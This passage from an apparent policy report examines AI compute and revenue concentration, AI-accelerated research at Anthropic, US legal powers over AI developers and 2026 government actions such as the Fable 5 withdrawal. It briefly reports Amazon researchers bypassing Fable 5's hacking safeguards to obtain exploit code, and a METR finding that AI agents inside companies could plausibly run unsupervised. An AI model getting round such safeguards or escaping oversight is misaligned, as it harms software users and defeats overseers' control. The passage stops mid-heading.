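They would come under strain much earlier. The two companies would take 30% of all newly installed compute in the first year and 95% in the fifth, leaving 5% for Google, Meta, China and everyone else. Dylan Patel forecasts that the two companies will be taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027, which is slightly ahead of this path.

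Data from November 2026 provide a rough check on Epoch's illustration. Epoch's *Data Insights* series estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If each company's compute rose in proportion to its spending, OpenAI would end 2026 with about 5.2 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic with about 4.8 million, out of a world total near 42 million. Their combined share would have risen from 18% to 24% in a year, almost exactly the pace in the illustration.

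But spending overstates the growth in compute when rents go up, and Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. If both companies paid 30% more for everything, their share would not have grown. Long-term contracts presumably protect them from much of the increase, so their share is probably between 18% and 24%. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium. A deal like that concentrates compute quickly because one frontier developer gets the use of another's chips.

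Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier developers' compute growth. In the longer run, the size of the whole industry is the obstacle. Investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Once the leaders have taken everyone else's share, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if that investment more than doubles every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

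Even on the fastest of these paths, compute is becoming concentrated in two developers of similar size. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Based on the spending figures, it would have about nine-tenths as much a year later.

Revenue is also concentrated. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, and Anthropic nearly caught up with OpenAI (Epoch AI, 2026). China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as these two companies, according to the summary of an October study in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

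### Models and prices

The market for models looks much more open. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of text models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

Most of these developers are far from the frontier, so the OECD also counts those on the "AI Economic Frontier". This frontier consists of the best model a customer can buy at each price, with quality measured by an index of common benchmarks. The number of developers with at least one model on it rose from 2 to 8 over three years. They include large technology companies and AI specialists, nearly all American or Chinese. A model typically stays on this frontier for only a few months.

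A cheap model of middling quality can be on the economic frontier if no model at its price is better. The eight developers on that frontier may therefore include three or four competing to build the most capable model, while the others compete on price with less capable ones. The OECD itself still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, halving roughly once a year. This is good for customers but weak evidence of competition. In the quantity-setting model of the previous section, prices fall in proportion to running costs whether there are two firms or ten, and running costs have been falling fast. The rapid turnover at the frontier is better evidence, because a firm with secure market power would not keep losing its place. A lower price per token (the small chunk of text by which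 developers charge) also does not always mean a lower bill, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may be rising.

Another test of dominance is how long others take to catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025.

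The lag also varies by subject. In October Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Even a half-year lead is short if dominance has to last a long time.

The OECD is more concerned about future competition than about competition today. It lists ways in which the market for models could stop being competitive, including AI systems that improve themselves and developers that reserve their best models for a few partners. Companies that own data centers and sell models could favor their own products. Lower prices and more entrants today would not rule out these outcomes, because each would come from control of inputs or of unreleased models.

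### The compute gap between the United States and China

One of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but is held back by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing per unit of energy.

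The largest sites matter for the largest training runs, although comparing two sites does not show each country's total computing power, and a developer can spread its work over several sites. A gap of this size is hard to reconcile with Chinese models being only months behind. Efficient training methods may explain part of the discrepancy. The House Homeland Security Committee's claim that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models could also explain it. If the committee is right, the lag could grow quickly once American companies released less.

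The gap affects concentration differently within each country. An American developer could pull far ahead of every Chinese developer and still have several American rivals with comparable compute. Chips are scarce in China, which gives the government a reason to pool them, but the evidence on data centers is not enough to tell whether it will.

### Whether AI research is speeding up for one developer

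If a developer's AI sped up its research more than its rivals' AI sped up theirs, the developer could gain a lead that chip counts would not predict. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

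METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

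It is harder to say how much of this acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. They thought other factors had probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

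Doubling the overall rate of progress would take a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, calculates how much faster methods would have to improve. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, or two and a half times as fast if they had contributed two-thirds of progress.

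Finding new methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of discovery varies with the square root of each, so tripling the pace with no extra compute would take nine times as much effective labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones faster, which raises Cotra's guess to around ten times. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

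There is little independent evidence for so large a number. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result supports a real speed-up but gives only a lower bound, and it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

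The same trend may simply reflect Anthropic getting the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration that year but had a similar one in late 2025. METR's own comparison gives this explanation some support, since the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. But METR says the lower figure could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

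Whether Anthropic's faster progress points to a more concentrated market depends on which account is right. If Anthropic was catching up, the faster progress brought it level with OpenAI and is not a reason to expect a growing lead. If its AI is now doing much of the research, the lead could grow, but only if rivals' AI helps them less.

Google DeepMind seemed at first to be such a rival. In October it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report for its newest model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and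 investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in a loose sense of the term, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements could be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while research gets harder, so that the overall pace stays the same. The laboratory's position might also have changed within weeks, or it might have made a bolder claim in an interview than in a safety report. Neither statement provides a measurement of Google DeepMind comparable to METR's. A company's account of its own index cannot establish that only Anthropic is accelerating, and Anthropic's result is uncertain enough that the speed-up could be only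 1.1 times.

### Why public models may understate a lead

Public rankings compare released models, and companies wait different lengths of time before releasing them. If the leader holds each new model for five months before release and its closest rival holds its own for one, a four-month lead in public is an eight-month lead in private. A company that releases early may also appear to be ahead of one that is still testing a better model.

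The evidence on Anthropic depends partly on such hidden models. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the release of a larger model called Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

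Some of the unreleased models, however, were only slightly ahead of public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that two internal models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than a public model with the same date, a gap of about three weeks at the recent rate of progress. A single jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the points well. The unreleased models therefore strengthen the case that progress is accelerating, but they don't show a large secret lead.

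A company may also lead because of how it uses its models. Epoch's *Data Insights* series found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Two companies with equally good models could progress at different speeds if one ran far more copies on its own research, and benchmarks of released models would not measure this difference.

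Measurements of concentration also miss what companies keep secret about their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help its competitors move faster. This suggests that the company believes it knows things its rivals do not, but any company would guard its research data, and outsiders cannot tell how much the secrets are worth.

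Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a related early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

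Measuring one developer's lead directly would require access to several companies' unreleased models at once. METR had such access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It used the access to study a different danger, and concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on their own without anyone's knowledge.

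## Legal powers to take over, merge or license AI developers

No American law lets the president create a single national AI developer. A president who wanted one could try to take over a company, merge or pool several, or let only one develop frontier AI. Each method depends on different statutes, and Congress could remove most of the obstacles by passing a new law.

### Taking over a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued Sawyer, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. The Court held that neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress authorized the seizure, and its rule that a president's power to take property must come from one or the other is still settled law.

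Later courts have relied mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three groups:

1. Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. The outcome is uncertain and depends on the circumstances.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied. The president wins only if the Constitution gives him the power regardless of Congress.

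A president who seized an AI developer without a new law would probably be in the third group, acting against the will of Congress. The original Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers had considered too slow for the steel companies. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court could treat the expiry as a refusal to grant the power. The government would reply that Congress let the power lapse but didn't forbid its use, which would move the case to the second group, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.

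The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a company's plant and run it if the company refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces under that law. But the provision covers "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized for military use, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as either.

Even a lawful takeover would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, which normally means its market value. In a 1949 case about a laundry the Army had taken over during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owners could also claim for the customers they had lost. In 1984 it held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which would help a developer claim payment for its weights and training methods. If investors valued the company at $500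 billion, the government could owe about that much. However, courts rarely block a taking that Congress has authorized, because the owners can sue for payment afterwards.

The government can also buy shares from a willing company, if Congress has provided the money and authority. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed to limit the Pentagon's direct equity investments, create an oversight board and require briefings, according to Williams (2026), *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

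Buying an AI developer would not guarantee the government its staff, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor and researchers can resign. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the pseudonymous jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that coercion could destroy what the government wanted. In jhallard's hypothetical, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. A few senior alignment researchers leave, and their teams need reorganizing. Investors then lower the company's valuation, which makes its commitments to buy compute harder to finance. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work, but by then the most advanced AI development is happening elsewhere.

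This is a thought experiment, and jhallard says it is not a legal analysis. Its best evidence is that Meta hired leading researchers with enormous pay packages but had not rejoined the top American developers by early 2026. A patriotic cause or a crisis might persuade more people to stay than jhallard assumes. The government would also depend less on them if AI systems could do most of the research.

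### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act is the strongest existing power to direct AI companies without owning them. Under the text published by GovInfo, the president can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract and put it ahead of all others. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The Commerce Department handles most orders to industry. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The section excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to assign researchers to a project.

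To issue an order under the Defense Production Act, the president need only consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the act defines national defense to include preparing for emergencies. Administrations have used the act for purposes as varied as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In October 2026 President Trump determined that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. A court would therefore be unlikely to reject an order on the ground that frontier AI has nothing to do with defense.

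A developer would have a better chance of objecting to what the government had ordered. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for a product it does not supply, or one from a customer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. A developer could cite these rules if officials wanted a model without safety training, which it may never have made. The department could rewrite the rules, but it would then have to defend its reading of the statute. Some lawyers also argue that forcing a developer to change what its model will write violates the First Amendment, but no court has settled the question.

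A government project that claimed most of the country's compute, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one might, would have to meet a further condition. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the government can use section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the president finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Advanced chips could plausibly qualify, but the case would be much weaker if the government took chips it did not need so that rivals could not train models.

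Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on December 11, 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The most recent extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11. It was part of a stopgap spending law signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A pending House bill would extend the act by five years and amend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of the civilian market in any material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

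If the act lapsed, the president would lose the power to issue new compulsory orders under section 101. Section 708, which lets competitors cooperate, has no expiry date.

### Merging or pooling several companies

The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce it by asking a court to block them. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all companies in the market by more than 100, to above 1,800. The estimates of compute in the previous section give a sum of about 2,200 for the five largest developers. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic merged, it would rise to about 5,800. A court would define a market and measure shares of sales rather than compute, but the merger would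 far exceed the thresholds under any likely definition.

A president who wanted a merger of AI developers could tell federal lawyers not to sue, but state attorneys general and injured competitors still could. A group of states kept fighting the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint after the Justice Department settled, but lost at trial in 2020. Judges can weigh national security arguments, but the Clayton Act contains no general exception for national security.

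Companies that stay separate but pool their work are subject to the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint research can be legal. A 1984 law, since extended to joint production, requires courts to weigh the benefits of such ventures against the harm to competition, and reduces the damages companies face if they notify the government in advance. An agreement to share safety tests would be fairly easy to defend, but it would be much harder for the leading developers to defend an agreement to stop competing on frontier models.

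The Sherman Act forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, such as exclusive contracts that shut out rivals, but it allows a company to become dominant by making a better product. One developer could therefore lawfully grow into a position that several could not lawfully reach by merging. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service because it is part of the government, so they would not apply to a laboratory that the federal government owned and ran.

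Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers private companies a narrower exemption. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, the president must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials can then help companies draw up a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must also find that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. Congress extended the life of these agreements from two years to five in 2009, according to notes to the U.S. Code.

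Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense if someone sues or prosecutes them under antitrust law. Under the amendments published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the government must have authorized and actively supervised the agreement, and the companies must prove that they qualify for the defense. They lose it if their opponent shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

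President Trump used this power on June 11, 2026, when he made the required finding for munitions, citing limits on weapons production, as Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reports. The government also used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) examines. An agreement to combine frontier AI development would go much further than coordinating supplies, and its legality is untested.

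### Letting only one developer proceed

The government could also restrict all developers and exempt one. It already has two powers that could partly do this, but a licensing system or a legal monopoly would need an act of Congress.

| Power | Who may use it | What triggers it | What it can compel | How a court could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A judgment that exports of an item threaten national security or foreign policy | A license before a company sends the item abroad or shares controlled technology with foreign nationals in the US | Ordinary review of agency decisions is unavailable; a company can argue that the order breaches the Constitution or exceeds the statute |
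| Secrecy orders | Patent commissioner, on a defense agency's advice | A patent application whose publication would harm national security | Silence about the invention, usually for renewable periods of a year | The owner can appeal to the Commerce Secretary, then sue; compensation is available |
| Licenses to train or release models | An agency chosen by Congress | A threshold set by Congress, such as an amount of compute | A halt to unlicensed work | Judges could review refusals and hear free-speech claims |
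| Legal state monopoly | An agency chosen by Congress | The new law itself | The transfer of facilities and an end to private ownership | Owners could demand compensation or challenge the law under the Constitution |

Export controls come closest to giving the government power over model releases. They formally leave a company free to train models and sell them to Americans, but a frontier developer has foreign customers and often foreign researchers, so a sudden license requirement can force it to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The Commerce Department could in theory license one developer and refuse the others. The refused companies would struggle to get a judge to review the department's reasons, but they could win by showing that it had punished them for their speech.

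Secrecy orders are much weaker, because a developer can avoid them by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. The ordinary classification system would not cover those methods either, since it applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it.

No federal law requires a license to train a frontier model. Congress could probably require one under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The main constitutional dispute would be about free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights, which no person writes or can read, deserve the same protection. Even if they do, the government could defend a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities rather than ideas.

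The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an example of a state monopoly created by law. It made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material and, with small exceptions for research, of the facilities that produced it. The Commission could hire private companies to run its plants. The Act made information about atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material secret from the moment the information was created, even in a private laboratory. In 1954, Congress allowed licensed companies to own reactors.

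An AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 might give one agency ownership of the largest training clusters and of every model above a set capability. It would be harder to pass and defend than the 1946 law. The government already owned the main nuclear facilities then, whereas AI companies and their investors would lose businesses they had built. Researchers have also published many of the basic methods of AI, and hundreds of millions of people use it.

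Banning private competitors might cost the government less than buying them. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas outlaw brewing without paying the brewers for their lost businesses. Modern courts weigh the owner's loss and expectations against the purpose of the rule, so companies that had legally invested hundreds of billions of dollars would have a stronger claim to compensation than the brewers had. Their claim would be stronger still if the government took over their data centers for its own use.

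### If a president ordered three developers to pool their compute

If a president ordered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to combine their computing power in one national project, it would have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, based on what the three companies used at the end of 2025. That was 28% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's operational AI compute.

The president would first need a statute, because without one *Youngstown* would leave the order very vulnerable to legal challenge. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act would be the obvious choice, provided it had not expired. Under it, the Commerce Department could place priority contracts for computing services or allocate the data centers directly. Priority contracts are much safer because businesses and officials have long experience with them.

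The government would also have to order the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, to put the project ahead of their other customers. The act protects suppliers from damages for contracts they break to obey. The displaced customers might get no compensation from the government either. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer who had lost a steel contract when the government requisitioned the mill's output during the First World War.

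At this point the project would have chips but no shared research. If the order also required the three companies to exchange weights and training methods, they could argue that section 101 does not cover such an exchange and that the government is taking their trade secrets. Their researchers could also refuse to join.

Antitrust law creates a further difficulty. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary Agreements and Plans of Action For Preparedness Programs* (2023), the Defense Production Act gives no antitrust immunity except the defense for voluntary agreements. Companies acting under a compulsory order would therefore lack that defense, although they could argue that they had no choice. A voluntary agreement under section 708 would be safer, but any of the three companies could decline to sign it. Officials could threaten a compulsory order to get them to negotiate, but a rival might then argue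 that the agreement was not voluntary.

Any of the companies could ask a federal district court for an injunction against the Commerce Secretary. In 1952 the steel companies obtained one about three weeks after the seizure. The government would have a stronger case than Truman did, because section 101 expressly mentions facilities and allocation. The companies would reply that Congress gave the president power to direct supplies but took away his power to requisition businesses. They could also cite a February 2026 Supreme Court decision that an emergency law allowing the president to regulate imports did not authorize tariffs. That decision suggests the justices will not read broad emergency language as permitting every major economic measure.

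A judge might well uphold only part of the order, letting the government buy priority access to the chips but blocking the forced exchange of weights and methods. The project could then train its own model on a very large cluster, but it would need researchers willing to work on it. The three developers would still exist and could resume competing with whatever compute the government left them.

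## What the US and Chinese governments have done so far

The US and Chinese governments have both gained influence over what AI developers may release and to whom, but neither has taken over a frontier developer, and no US president has ordered American developers to pool their compute. The US government gained most of this influence between February and July 2026, largely through powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

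The Trump administration had started in the opposite direction. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 order on AI safety, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that his own 2026 order contains some similar tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon, then an ordinary customer with four competing suppliers, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

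### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

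On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential to national security.

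Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He did not carry out the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that the formal notices arrived on March 4 in two letters citing different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

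The courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and misapplied the law on supply chain risks. Part of her evidence was that Pentagon officials were still pursuing a contract immediately after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not dispute that Anthropic had no back door into the copies the military was using.

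Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a 2018 procurement law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work for the military, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the judges said the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

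Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, since Judge Lin thought the government had set out to punish a critic and the appeals court saw an ordinary contract dispute. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts its contractors run, but Judge Lin held that the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic was illegal.

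Under the appeals court's reasoning, the Pentagon could apply the same definition to any of Anthropic's rivals, because all developers shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes Anthropic's October 13 petition for a rehearing, in which the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

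Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended the Pentagon after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work.

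The petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to hear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic had told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its revenue still grew fast enough to nearly match OpenAI's by August.

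### The June order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking. Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asks developers to let the government examine such models early.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how much longer the public may have to wait.

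The administration wrote its denial that it was creating a licensing regime into Section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The wording came out of an internal dispute. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this language. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory.

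Most early readers believed the denial. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration was still reluctant to regulate AI. Just Security, a legal publication, noted that the order cited no statute that could support a mandatory system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found a statute it could use against a particular model.

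### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks said that the White House asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

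The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argues that treating every such flaw as grounds for a recall would halt nearly all new releases industry-wide.

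Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted to sell Fable 5 again, but it named the models, so others can check the results. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

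Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, nineteen days after its withdrawal.

The government gained commitments from Anthropic as well as a repaired model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick setting out what the company had agreed to. Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials expanded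 access before release, staff to work alongside their evaluators and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier voluntary work, but the threat of renewed restrictions now gave the company a strong reason to keep doing it.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. It objected that this order had none of those features. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

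### The limited release of GPT-5.6

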